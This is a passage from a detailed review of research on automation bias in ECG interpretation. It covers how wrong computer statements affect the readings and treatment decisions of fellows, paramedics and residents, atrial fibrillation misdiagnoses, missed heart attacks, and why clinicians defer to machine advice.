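The 2018 paper also tested whether a fellow's confidence, age, experience and specialty could predict whether their reading was right. The best model was correct in 64.67% of cases, compared with about 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. A department that asked for a second opinion only when the first reader felt unsure would therefore miss many errors, particularly among specialists, because cardiology fellows were more confident than the others even in readings that the researchers graded "dangerously incorrect".

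### How closely the Brno experiment resembles practice

Half the proposals in Brno were wrong, a higher error rate than most clinicians would see. Even the Polish machine misread only about 39% of ECGs. Readers who notice frequent mistakes tend to become wary. If that happened in Brno, fellows would follow wrong statements more often on a ward where the machine is usually right. However, nobody told the fellows which proposals were wrong, which would have limited their wariness.

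The fellows also had no information about the patient. In practice, a doctor usually knows whether the person has crushing chest pain or has come for a routine check, and can weigh the machine's statement against that. *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation* tested how much such context helps medical students and residents. A short case description improved accuracy only slightly overall, though residents gained more than students. For rhythm disorders, senior students and residents gained 3 percentage points. Accuracy improved more for abnormal wave shapes, which include the signs of a heart attack.

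A history might therefore help a doctor to reject a false "acute heart attack" more than a false "atrial fibrillation". The study didn't test this, because it varied the case description and not the automated statement. *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions* (Hillson, Connelly and Liu, 1995) combined case descriptions with automated statements, giving 40 family physicians and general internists ten cases with ECGs. But a history doesn't always prevent harm. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (Southern and Arnsten, 2009) supplied a brief history and found that a wrong statement changed the treatment residents recommended, though not how they read the ECG.

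The answer sheet in Brno may also have encouraged agreement. Fellows could confirm a proposal at once, but to reject it they had to write down a diagnosis of their own. Over-reading in a hospital has the same imbalance, since signing a statement takes less work than correcting it, so the answer sheet probably makes the experiment more realistic. But the experiment had no time limit, which is less realistic because a doctor in a busy emergency department has less opportunity to compare the statement with the twelve leads.

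The fellows also saw the same tracings repeatedly, so they may have remembered some. Memory can't explain much of the difference between the first two phases, though, because four weeks is long enough to forget most of 100 ECGs and the researchers balanced the order of those phases. Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997), in *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*, avoided the problem by building 40 pairs of clinically similar ECGs and putting an automated interpretation on one of each pair, so their 22 cardiologists never had to read the same tracing twice. Their readers were also experienced, whereas Novotny and colleagues acknowledge that they could not recruit consultants for the Brno study, so its results apply to doctors in training.

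### Paramedics and real errors about heart attacks

A British trial avoids two of these weaknesses, because it used messages that ECG machines had actually printed and compared each reading directly with the same person's unaided reading. Pilbery, Teare and colleagues (2015), in *The Recognition of STEMI by Paramedics and the Effect of Computer inTerpretation*, collected 48 ECGs from outside hospital. Each showed either a STEMI or a pattern that resembles one, and two senior emergency doctors decided which ones showed a STEMI.

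Paramedics took part online, and each read 12 of the ECGs. Three showed a STEMI that the machine had recognised, three showed a STEMI that it had missed, three showed a harmless or different condition that it had correctly not called a STEMI, and three showed such a condition that it had mistaken for a STEMI. The paramedics saw each ECG for up to 60 seconds, with the machine's message either visible or hidden, and had to say whether the ECG showed a STEMI. At least two weeks later they saw the same 12 again, with the previously visible messages hidden and the previously hidden ones visible.

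The analysis covers the 150 paramedics who finished both rounds, and so 1,800 pairs of readings.

| Correct answers | Message hidden | Message visible |
|---|---|---|
| Machine correct | 758 of 900 (84%) | 785 of 900 (87%) |
| Machine wrong | 690 of 900 (77%) | 639 of 900 (71%) |
| All ECGs | 1,448 of 1,800 (80%) | 1,424 of 1,800 (79%) |

A wrong message reduced paramedics' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The question had only two answers, so a paramedic who was wrong on these ECGs had given the same answer as the machine. This happened in 23% of readings with the message hidden and 29% with it visible. About four-fifths of these errors would therefore have occurred without the message, an even larger proportion than among Tsai and colleagues' residents.

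The paired design also shows how inconsistent readers are. On the ECGs that the machine had misread, paramedics were right without the message and wrong with it 128 times, but wrong without it and right with it 77 times. A misleading message can't plausibly have helped in all 77 cases, so most of those changes probably reflect ordinary variation between attempts at hard tracings. The net effect of the message was 51 more wrong readings.

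This loss was statistically significant, unlike the one in the residents' trial. Pilbery and colleagues estimate that a wrong message multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.81). They estimate that a correct message multiplied the odds by 1.80, but the confidence interval, 0.84 to 4.91, is also consistent with no benefit.

Their calculation allows for clustering, the tendency of answers from the same person, or about the same ECG, to resemble each other. An analysis that treats such answers as independent overstates how much information the study contains. The description of the Brno regression mentions no adjustment for clustering, so its confidence interval for the effect of having no proposal (1.23 to 1.60) is probably too narrow. The Brno finding that proposals affect accuracy is better supported, because the researchers also compared each fellow's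 results across conditions.

The British trial was a feasibility study for a larger one, and its sample was far from ideal. It recruited volunteers through social media and word of mouth, and 104 of the 254 who signed up did not finish, so those who completed the unpaid test may be unusually interested in ECGs. Reading ECGs in a browser at home also involves no patient and none of the distractions of an ambulance.

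### Do automated statements help on balance?

Several studies have measured the average effect of correct and incorrect automated statements combined, and most found an improvement. In *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation* (1983), nine readers interpreted ECGs from 180 patients whose diagnoses were known from other evidence. Their average accuracy was 54% before they saw the computer's report and 62% after. The computer alone was right in 76% of cases. Because the readers always saw the report after their first interpretation, some of the gain could come from reading the ECG a second time.

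A much larger and more recent study has the same weakness. GE HealthCare's *The future of algorithms for ECG interpretation* describes research by Anthony Kashou in which about 900 health professionals and students read 30 ECGs with a clinical description, then read them again with the computer's interpretation added. Accuracy improved by 15%, and readings took 52 seconds less on average. People usually work faster on an ECG they have already studied, so the time saved can't all be credited to the computer. The 15% is an average over all the ECGs, so it doesn't show how accurately people read them when the computer was wrong. The account also comes from a company that sells ECG software.

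Goodacre, Webster and Morris (2001), in *Do computer generated ECG reports improve interpretation*, found no clear benefit from computer reports. Ten junior doctors in a British emergency department each read 50 ECGs, half of them with a computer report. They made major errors in 18.4% of readings with the report and 22.4% without it (p = 0.13). The computer made major errors on only two of the 50 ECGs, so the study provides almost no evidence about the effect of wrong statements. It does show that the doctors rejected or overlooked a good deal of correct advice, because copying the reports would have given them a major error rate of about 4%.

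All of these averages depend on how often the computer was right in the sample. A simple calculation separates that share from the reader's response. Let *p* be the share of statements that are correct, *G* the gain in accuracy from a correct statement and *L* the loss from a wrong one. The average change in accuracy is:

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

The gain (*G*) from correct statements and the loss (*L*) from wrong ones cancel out when the share of correct statements (*p*) is *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*). In Tsai and colleagues' trial, accuracy rose by 15.0 points with a correct statement and fell by 8.4 points with a wrong one, so *p* is 8.4 ÷ 23.4, or about 36%. If these figures are taken at face value, a machine that was wrong more often than right could still improve average accuracy.

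The figure is only an illustration. The 8.4-point loss is uncertain and could be zero, in which case even a machine that was rarely right would help. If the loss were 19 points, the upper end of the rough range, the break-even share would be 56%. The gain and the loss were also measured on different sets of ECG findings. The sets were not equally hard, since residents working without help got 53.1% of one right and 56.7% of the other. It is unknown how much a correct machine reading would have helped on the second set.

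Applying the same formula to the other trials gives very different answers. The Brno rows use the unaided accuracies from the 2015 paper.

| Readers | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Break-even share of correct statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents (Tsai and colleagues) | 15.0 points | 8.4 points | 36% |
| Cardiology fellows (Brno) | 36.0 points | 7.2 points | 17% |
| Other fellows (Brno) | 50.5 points | 8.5 points | 14% |
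| Paramedics (Pilbery and colleagues) | 3.0 points | 5.7 points | 65% |

Wrong automated statements did similar harm in each group, and nearly all of the variation comes from how much correct ones helped. Brno's fellows had to name a diagnosis from many possibilities and often failed, so a correct proposal could help them a lot, and the scoring inflated that help further. The paramedics answered a yes-or-no question and were already right about 80% of the time, which left less to improve. The better readers are at a task, the more reliable the machine has to be before it improves their average accuracy, so a hospital can't apply one group's break-even figure to another.

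Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally. The Brno researchers graded an answer as dangerously incorrect if it could lead to the wrong treatment or to none. One ECG showed a heart attack together with right bundle branch block, a conduction fault. A fellow who reported only the block was right about the block but missed the heart attack. Even without computer-proposed diagnoses, 10.2% of cardiology fellows' readings and 16.3% of other fellows' readings were dangerously incorrect in the 2015 paper.

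Heart attack software could improve average accuracy and still cause this kind of harm. The conventional program that found 58 of 100 STEMIs and raised no false alarms on 100 other tracings was right 79% of the time, which is above the paramedics' break-even share. If their average gain and loss applied, the program's messages would add about one correct reading per 100 ECGs. But its only errors were missed STEMIs, so any clinician it misled would miss a heart attack.

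The formula can account for such differences by giving lost correct readings more weight than gained ones. If a lost reading counts ten times as much, the break-even share in the residents' trial rises from 36% to 85%. If a machine is right on 950 of 1,000 ECGs, then at the rates in the residents' trial, clinicians would gain about 143 correct readings from its statements and lose about 4. The harm would outweigh the benefit only if each lost reading mattered more than about 34 times as much as each gained one, which is quite possible if the gained readings are mostly of minor conduction delays and the lost ones are of blocked arteries.

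## Do wrong statements change what happens to patients?

Wrong automated statements can change a patient's treatment. In one experiment, a false "acute MI" (heart attack) statement tripled the share of doctors who recommended urgent treatment to reopen an artery, although it did not measurably change how they read the ECG. Hospital and primary care records document patients who took drugs for atrial fibrillation they did not have. It is much less certain how many of these mistakes doctors would have made without the machine, or how many patients come to harm after a wrong "normal".

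### The same reading, a different treatment

In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten gave 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine a short case description and one ECG. *Article review*, a blog post about the trial, adds that the patient had a normal angiogram and that her chest pain came from pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart.

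Some residents received a copy of the ECG with the false statement "ST elevation consider inferior injury or acute infarct" and, between rows of asterisks, "ACUTE MI", while the others received a copy without a statement. Each resident classified the ECG as diagnostic of ischaemia or infarction, non-diagnostic, or normal. They then chose urgent revascularisation (restoring blood flow through the artery), maximal drug treatment for ischaemia, or minimal drug treatment. The correct answers were "non-diagnostic" and minimal drug treatment.

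The two groups wanted to respond to the ECG differently, although they did not differ significantly in how they classified it (p = 0.62).

| Recommended urgent revascularisation | With the false statement | With no statement | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 105 residents | 30% | 10% | 0.01 |
| The 48 who read ischaemia or infarction | 54% | 25% | 0.048 |

The percentages and p-value in the second row fit 15 of 28 residents with the statement and 5 of 20 without it. Those in the first row imply 16 or 17 recommendations with the statement and 5 without. Nearly everyone who recommended revascularisation had therefore already misread the ECG as ischaemia. The false statement seems to have made residents who misread the ECG more willing to act on their mistake.

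A study that scored only how clinicians read the ECG would have found no harm here. The experiments with the Brno fellows and the British paramedics scored only that, so they may underestimate the effect of wrong statements on patients. The printout gives no new diagnosis to a doctor who already suspects a heart attack, but it may make the doctor confident enough to call in the catheterisation team.

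The trial used a single tracing, so its result may not hold for other ECGs, let alone for other diagnoses. It also can't rule out an effect on readings, because with roughly 50 residents in each group it would usually miss a change of 8 percentage points, about the drop in residents' accuracy that Tsai and colleagues found. The result for the 48 residents is also fragile. If one fewer of the 15 had chosen revascularisation, the p-value would have been about 0.08.

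Residents picked their handouts from a concealed stack at teaching conferences, a method Southern and Arnsten call quasi-random allocation. The treatment decisions were hypothetical. On a ward, a resident who suspected a heart attack could repeat the ECG, wait for a blood test or ask a cardiologist, and any of these might prevent an unnecessary procedure.

### From a false "atrial fibrillation" to a prescription

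Records of real patients show how often such safeguards fail, at least for atrial fibrillation. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) searched the ECG archive of a region in southern Sweden where all 31 primary care centres used the same software. For each adult whose printout mentioned atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter in the first half of 2016, experts reread the first such ECG. Doctors give anticoagulants for both rhythms, so a false diagnosis of either can lead to unnecessary anticoagulation.

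The software labelled 988 patients as having atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, and 89 of the labels (9.0%) were false. Flutter labels were wrong more often (27 of 80, or 34%) than fibrillation labels (62 of 908, or 7%). Premature beats explained about half of the errors.

The researchers found the primary care physician's own reading in the records of 77 of the 89 patients. The physician had accepted the false diagnosis in 36 cases (47%) and corrected it in 41 (53%). Twelve of the 36 patients whose physician accepted the false diagnosis started anticoagulants because of it. Of every 1,000 patients the software labelled, about 90 had a false label and 12 took an anticoagulant inappropriately. Among all 13,011 people who had an ECG at these centres in that half-year, inappropriate anticoagulation affected about 1 in 1,100.

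Because 12 readings are missing, the share of the 89 false labels that went uncorrected could be anywhere from 40%, if the physicians in those cases corrected every error, to 54%, if they corrected none.

About half of the misdiagnosed patients had come for a routine appointment, such as one for high blood pressure or diabetes, and only 3% had come because of palpitations. Besides prescribing drugs, physicians sent ten patients to an emergency department and five to a hospital outpatient clinic, and referred one for cardioversion, a procedure that resets the heart's rhythm. Others had an ultrasound scan of the heart or wore a portable ECG recorder. In nine cases the physician asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time. These physicians may have asked because they already doubted the automated reading, so routinely asking a cardiologist might not work as well.

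Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeding among the 12 patients on anticoagulants, but a group that small would probably have had none anyway. They cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients per year of treatment. If all 12 had taken the drugs for a full year, 0.3 to 0.5 major bleeds would have been expected, and the chance of none would have been 60% to 70%.

An older hospital study, *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004), found the same sequence of errors in larger numbers. It reviewed 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients that software had labelled "atrial fibrillation". The label was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%), which came from 382 patients (35%). The ordering physician failed to correct the error for 92 patients, and 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control heart rhythm.

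| Step | Lindow and colleagues | Bogun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the automated diagnosis | 988 | 1,085 |
| Diagnosis false | 89 (9% of those labelled) | 382 (35% of those labelled) |
| Physician known not to have corrected it | 36 (40% of the false diagnoses) | 92 (24% of the false diagnoses) |
| Inappropriate drug treatment | 12 (33% of those uncorrected) | 39 (42% of those uncorrected) |
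| Treated, as a share of all labelled patients | 1.2% | 3.6% |

The hospital physicians corrected a larger share of the false diagnoses than the Swedish physicians, but the share of labelled patients who received inappropriate treatment was three times as high in the hospital study because the software mislabelled almost four times as large a share of patients. Part of that gap arises because Bogun and colleagues included repeat ECGs, which gave some patients several chances of a false label, whereas Lindow and colleagues used one ECG per person. The last two rows also differ slightly in scope, since the Swedish count covers only anticoagulants. One Swedish patient received a beta blocker and one received digoxin, both of which slow the heart.

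Bogun and colleagues also found that 90 patients had unnecessary tests and 43 were left with a wrong final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation. This form comes and goes, so the mistake is hard to undo because a later ECG with a normal rhythm doesn't contradict it. In Sweden, only 5 of the 12 patients on anticoagulants later received a correct diagnosis, either at follow-up or from the regional service that supervises these drugs. Wang, Seow and colleagues report in *Rhythmic chaos* (2017) that cardiologists often receive referrals for atrial fibrillation that only the computer had diagnosed.

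Physicians in other hospitals caught more of the errors. Bae, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, found 217 automated errors about atrial fibrillation, including both missed cases and false diagnoses. Of these errors, 17 (7.8%) remained uncorrected. Some of those patients had inappropriate tests or treatment, but none suffered serious consequences. The percentage is low partly because the researchers also counted an error as corrected if a repeat ECG produced the right automated statement.

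### Conflicting accounts of the 2004 study

Some later articles misreport Bogun and colleagues' results. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023), an article about chatbots in infectious disease medicine, reports the figures correctly. *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* (Bittencourt, 2025), an editorial in a cardiology journal, gives much higher figures for a 2004 study of false atrial fibrillation that is evidently the same one.

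| Account | False diagnoses left uncorrected | Inappropriate treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues' abstract | 92 of 382 patients (24%) | 39 of 382 patients (10%) |
| Schwartz and colleagues | One-quarter | 10% |
| Lindow and colleagues | 24% | 42% |
| Bittencourt | More than two-thirds | One-third |

The 42% clearly comes from the 92 patients whose diagnosis nobody corrected, 39 of whom were treated. Lindow and colleagues present it as if it applied to every patient in the study. They also describe the 382 patients as 382 ECGs.

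Bittencourt's "more than two-thirds" does not match any figure in the abstract. The physicians corrected about three-quarters of the false diagnoses, so the editorial may have reversed the result. The two references beside the claim do not support it, because they concern how people monitor automated systems, one of them in a flight simulator. A reader who relied on the editorial would believe that false diagnoses led to inappropriate treatment three times as often as they did.

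### What the records leave out

None of these studies can show how many patients received the wrong treatment because of the automated statement. That would require comparing them with similar patients whose physicians read the same kinds of ECG without an automated statement. Some of the 36 Swedish physicians who accepted a false diagnosis might have made the same mistake on their own.

The experiments give a rough idea of how many of the Swedish errors the statements caused. About half of the errors by Tsai and colleagues' residents would have occurred without the statements, as would about four-fifths of those by the British paramedics. If the same were true of the Swedish errors, the statements would account for 7 to 18 of the 36 accepted diagnoses and 2 to 6 of the 12 unnecessary courses of anticoagulants. This is only an illustration, because the readers and the ECGs were different.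 The true number could also be higher, because a statement may persuade a doctor to treat even when the doctor would have misread the ECG without it, as Southern and Arnsten's trial suggests.

The same problem affects a figure from a 2019 study of atrial fibrillation by Smith, the emergency physician who collected the falsely "normal" ECGs. When a conventional program was wrong, the physician's over-reading was right in only 62% of cases. Smith quotes this figure on his blog and concludes that the computer's interpretation had impaired the over-reading. It may have, but the ECGs that a program misreads are probably harder than average for physicians too.

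The records also omit the benefits of correct statements. Lindow and colleagues followed up the 89 patients with a false diagnosis, but not the 899 with a correct one. Without the automated reading, physicians might have overlooked atrial fibrillation in some of those 899, and treatment may have spared a few of them a stroke. An estimate of the net effect on patients must include the 899 as well.

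Both Lindow and colleagues and Bogun and colleagues found their patients by searching for printouts that mentioned atrial fibrillation, so their studies also left out anyone who had it but whose printout read "sinus rhythm." Bae and colleagues avoided this by having two cardiologists reread all 10,279 ECGs in their collection, and they found more missed cases than false ones.

Katoh, Yashima and colleagues (2021), in *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, describe several Japanese patients whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for years because the machine printed "normal sinus rhythm". They also show the ECG of a 71-year-old man who had atrial fibrillation at a local health check. The machine instead reported a minor conduction delay and a harmless irregularity, and he was told to come back in a year.

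In a more urgent case, a 50-year-old woman saw her family doctor about dizziness. Her ventricles were beating 35 times a minute because no signals were reaching them from the atria, a condition called complete heart block. The machine printed "first degree" block, the mildest kind. She was transferred to hospital and later received a pacemaker. Katoh and colleagues gathered these ECGs as examples of software errors, so the cases can't show how often such errors endanger patients. The report also doesn't establish whether the clinicians relied on the printout.

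### Heart attacks after a "normal" statement

Researchers counting missed heart attacks have to start with patients known to have had one and look back at the machine's reading of their first ECG. McLaren, Smith and two colleagues (2023) did this using seven years of emergency calls to the catheterisation laboratory from two urban academic emergency departments. Of the 536 patients, 394 had an acutely diseased artery that needed treatment. The machine had labelled the first ECG "normal" or "otherwise normal" in 16 of those 394 (4.1%).

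The emergency physician recognised the heart attack on that ECG in six of the 16 cases. Those six patients reached the laboratory an average of 80 minutes after arrival, compared with 238 minutes for the other ten. Heart muscle dies while the artery stays blocked, so an extra delay of more than two and a half hours can cause permanent damage.

The delay measures the effect of missing the heart attack, for whatever reason. It doesn't isolate the effect of the "normal" statement, because the machine printed "normal" for all 16 patients. The six ECGs that physicians recognised may have been easier to read, or those patients may have looked more ill. The average also covers only ten people, so one patient who waited 12 hours would raise it by nearly an hour. To isolate the effect of the statement, researchers would have to compare these patients with others whose ECGs were just as subtle but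 carried a warning or no statement.

Two of McLaren's cases suggest that the machine was not always the only problem. One patient had a complete blockage of the main artery at the front of the heart. The machine's reading and the cardiologist's final interpretation were both "normal" for the first ECG and for a second one an hour later. The staff acted only after a blood test showed a high level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and the patient reached the laboratory 145 minutes after arrival. In the second case, a blinded cardiologist also labelled both ECGs "otherwise normal", but the emergency physician had recognised the heart attack on the first one, and the patient reached the laboratory in 95 minutes.

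The 4.1% is probably too low as an estimate for all blocked arteries. Like the studies of Queen of Hearts, this one included only patients for whom someone had called the laboratory. It left out people with a blocked artery who were admitted with a diagnosis of "non-STEMI", often with subtle ECG changes that software misses. Kusterbeck's *Computer-Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion* reports Smith's estimate that about 30% of non-STEMI patients have an acutely blocked artery. The study also left out anyone who went home with an undiagnosed heart attack.

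Several smaller studies were more reassuring. *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG* cites evidence that 99% of "normal" statements in emergency departments are correct, with no missed STEMI. This can be consistent with McLaren's result because, where few patients are having a heart attack, the 4% of heart attacks that the machine misses can be a tiny fraction of the ECGs it calls normal.

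McLaren mainly objects to how those studies judged whether a "normal" statement was correct. They used a cardiologist's reading of the ECG or whether the patient had an emergency angiogram, not the patient's eventual outcome. His patient with the blocked front artery would count as a success for the software by the first standard, because the cardiologist agreed with it. Strunk (2024), in *Emergent Cath Lab Activations with “Normal” Computer ECG Interpretations*, adds that many of the reassuring studies were short and covered small groups of relatively low-risk patients.

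### Deaths after a correct warning

Official investigations into individual deaths mostly describe a different failure, in which staff did not act on a warning the machine printed. Coronial's *Coroner's Finding* (2020) describes a 65-year-old man in an Australian hospital who had chest pain a week after gallbladder surgery. The machine correctly printed "Acute MI" on one ECG and "Inferior infarct, acute" on another. The nurses believed automated statements were unreliable and tried to interpret the tracings themselves, and the man died the same day.

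English coroners have described similar cases. In Judiciary UK's *Thomas Gibson*, the machine reported a man's ECG as abnormal. A junior doctor read it as showing a normal rhythm, and a more senior colleague saw that it was abnormal but thought no immediate action was necessary. The hospital sent him home, and he later died. In Judiciary UK's *Prabhabai Cangi*, an ambulance crew left a woman to see her own doctor after an abnormal ECG. The coroner found that she would probably not have died when she did if the crew had taken her to hospital.

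These cases show that patients can also die when clinicians distrust a correct reading, but they don't show that this is a more common danger than trusting a wrong one. Such deaths are easier to detect because a coroner can find the ignored "acute MI" warning in the file. If the clinician agreed with a wrong "normal" reading, the error goes unnoticed unless somebody rereads the tracing.

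## Why do trained readers follow a wrong statement?

The trials with residents and paramedics showed that many readers would have misread the same ECG without the automated reading. This doesn't explain the remaining errors, and the ECG trials narrow down the other possible explanations but don't establish which is correct.

A physician may sign a printout that reads "atrial fibrillation" when the patient has a normal rhythm with a few premature beats and a tremor. There are at least four possible explanations for this, and each predicts something different.

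| Explanation | What the physician did | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Studied the tracing but judged it too close to the printed phrase | Answers shift towards the statement even after a full look, and shift less if the reader commits to an answer first |
| Shortened search | Stopped looking for P waves once there was an answer | Readers examine less of the tracing and do worse when rushed |
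| Lack of skill | Looked, but couldn't tell P waves from tremor | Weak readers make most of the errors, many of them without the statement too |
| Reasonable deference | Had doubts but thought the machine more likely to be right | Readers follow more when they are unsure or the machine has a good record, and less once they have seen it fail |

Some findings fit nearly all of these explanations. If inexperienced readers follow wrong statements more often, the reason could be that they lack the skill to refute them, that they have better reason to defer, or that their first impression is weaker and does less to counter an anchor. So even a clear difference between the cardiology fellows and the others in Brno would have been little help in identifying the cause.

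### How large is the effect elsewhere in medicine?

Articles on medical AI often state that wrong decision support raises the risk of an incorrect judgement by 26%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits the figure to a 2017 review, which took it from an older review, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011). The figure is based on only four studies, which compared clinicians given wrong advice with clinicians given no advice.

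The 26% is a relative increase, so if clinicians got 20 cases in 100 wrong unaided, they would get about 25 wrong with bad advice. The increases in the ECG trials were similar. A wrong message raised the paramedics' errors from 210 to 261 in 900 readings, an increase of 24%, and the residents' error rate by 19%. These results don't independently confirm the estimate, because the pooled research included ECG interpretation. We also can't tell from the estimate whether readers stopped looking or looked and then deferred to the advice.

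### How many readers could catch a mistake?

*Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations* (Cook, Oh and Pusic, 2020) combined 78 studies of how well physicians and students read ECGs, with more than 10,000 participants according to NEJM Journal Watch. Pooled accuracy was 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practising physicians, and 75% for cardiologists and cardiology fellows.

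These percentages are only a rough guide to how many readers could catch a machine's error. Accuracy varied widely between the studies, which used different ECGs and different standards. Readers can also catch an error without making a full diagnosis. For example, a physician who finds a P wave before every beat can reject "atrial fibrillation" without knowing what else is wrong. The Brno fellows often dismissed a wrong proposal without finding the right diagnosis. On the other hand, the tracings that software misreads are probably harder to read than average.

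Lack of skill explains why readers and machines make the same mistakes, but it doesn't easily explain why accuracy falls when a wrong statement appears. Someone who can't read the tracing should get it wrong with or without the statement, unless they guess correctly. The paramedics answered yes or no, so one who was guessing would be right half the time, but always wrong after adopting a wrong message. If 11.4% of their readings were such guesses, that alone would produce the 5.7-point loss.

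Guessing explains the Brno results less well, because the fellows had to name a diagnosis and a blind guess would rarely be right. Wrong proposals still lowered their scores by 7 or 8 points. Some of these fellows probably knew enough to reach the right answer sometimes, but not enough to keep it when the printout gave a different one. Their errors would then come from both lack of skill and deference.

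### When does deferring make sense?

A resident who disagrees with the machine has to decide which of them is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the machine is right on 90% of ECGs, a resident is right on 56%, and their errors are independent. Only the machine will be right on 39.6% of ECGs (0.90 × 0.44), and only the resident on 5.6% (0.10 × 0.56). So when exactly one of them is right, it is the machine about 88% of the time.

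The table shows the same calculation using Cook and colleagues' accuracies and two error rates given earlier, Guglin and Thatai's 10% and Kraik and colleagues' 39.5%.

| Reader | Reader's accuracy | Machine is the one that's right, if it errs on 10% | Machine is the one that's right, if it errs on 39.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 42% | 93% | 68% |
| Resident | 56% | 88% | 55% |
| Practising physician | 69% | 80% | 41% |
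| Cardiologist or cardiology fellow | 75% | 75% | 34% |

Even a cardiologist with no other information would do better to defer to the more accurate machine, but practising physicians and cardiologists should trust their own reading over that of the less accurate one. These figures are only illustrative, because machines and people tend to misread the same tracings and the studies counted errors differently.

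How much a physician should trust the machine also depends on which statement it prints. A physician who trusts it because it gets most normal ECGs right may extend that trust to its statements about abnormal rhythms, which matter more and were wrong about four times in ten in Shah and Rubin's study.

Some ECG evidence fits well with the idea that readers defer to the automated statement. In *Impact of computer-interpreted ECGs on the accuracy of healthcare professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023), the study of about 900 health professionals and students described earlier, every professional group became more accurate after seeing the automated statement. Medical students gained most (19.9%) and cardiology fellows least (10.9%), as expected if weaker readers have more to gain from the machine, though rereading the ECGs may also have helped.

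In Southern and Arnsten's trial, a false "acute MI" reading barely changed how residents read the ECG, but it made those who already suspected a heart attack more willing to treat it. The residents seem to have counted the machine's reading as a second opinion. It is unlikely that they simply examined the ECG less carefully, because that should also have changed their readings. The machine's agreement was weak support for their diagnosis if the same feature of the tracing had misled both.

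Evidence from outside ECGs suggests that wrong advice can mislead physicians even when it doesn't come from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that attributed the same incorrect advice either to an AI system or to a human expert. Physicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If the same is true of ECGs, trained readers may follow a wrong statement because uncertain people tend to take advice, rather than because they are especially inclined to trust automation.

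Readers don't defer consistently, however. The junior doctors in Goodacre and colleagues' trial made far more major errors than the computer reports they were given. Readers are also likely to defer more when they are unsure. In a study of skin lesions that Goddard cites in her doctoral thesis, physicians changed their diagnosis in 24% of cases where a decision support system disagreed with them, and did so less often when confident. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy among the Brno fellows, so a reader who defers only when unsure will often defer when they shouldn't.

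Reasonable deference also requires people to revise their trust when the machine fails. Otherwise, trusting it may still improve their decisions on average, but only by luck. Vinas and colleagues reported in 2026 that 223 physicians failed to learn from outcomes that contradicted an AI, though the task was not ECG reading. Clinicians who check automated ECG readings may have even less opportunity to learn, because many never hear what happened to the patient.

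A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, shows how strongly a system's early accuracy can influence a reader. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion correct | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
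|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these drops, like the headline figures from Brno, overstate the harm of bad advice. Experience reduced the drop but did not remove it. The result is consistent with radiologists deferring to the system after ten correct suggestions in a row, but no group started with an unreliable system, so the experiment can't show how much those early correct suggestions mattered.

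### Did they look, and did they weigh it fairly?

A reader who signs without looking accepts right and wrong statements equally often. In Brno, cardiology fellows accepted 30.7% of wrong proposals and the other fellows accepted 42.3%, so each group copied without looking in at most that share of readings. The true shares must be lower, because some fellows looked and were persuaded or would have made the same mistake alone.

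A physician may also start a search but end it too early. They might check the rhythm strip for irregular beats, find them, and never look for P waves. The ECG trials scored answers and did not track eye movements, so they can't show whether this happened. Goddard's thesis reviews research from other fields in which people under time pressure checked automated advice less. It also cites a study of diagnostic errors in which the most common cognitive fault was stopping the search too early.

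The closest direct evidence again comes from breast screening. In a study that Sánchez reviews, ten NHS readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their gaze. On cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were incorrect. The study was small and had an unusually large share of AI errors, but it suggests that a missing warning can change where people look.

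An ECG equivalent would be a printout that correctly reports right bundle branch block but omits a heart attack, or one that wrongly says "normal". *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is thought to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. It adds that people are least likely to notice errors when the system is usually reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is ending. An emergency physician handed a "normal" ECG near the end of a busy night shift can meet all of these conditions.

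Anchoring is harder still to isolate. On a numerical task, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. With equal influence, an expert who first estimated 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would settle on 50%. The AI's influence grew under time pressure. In about 7% of cases, experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

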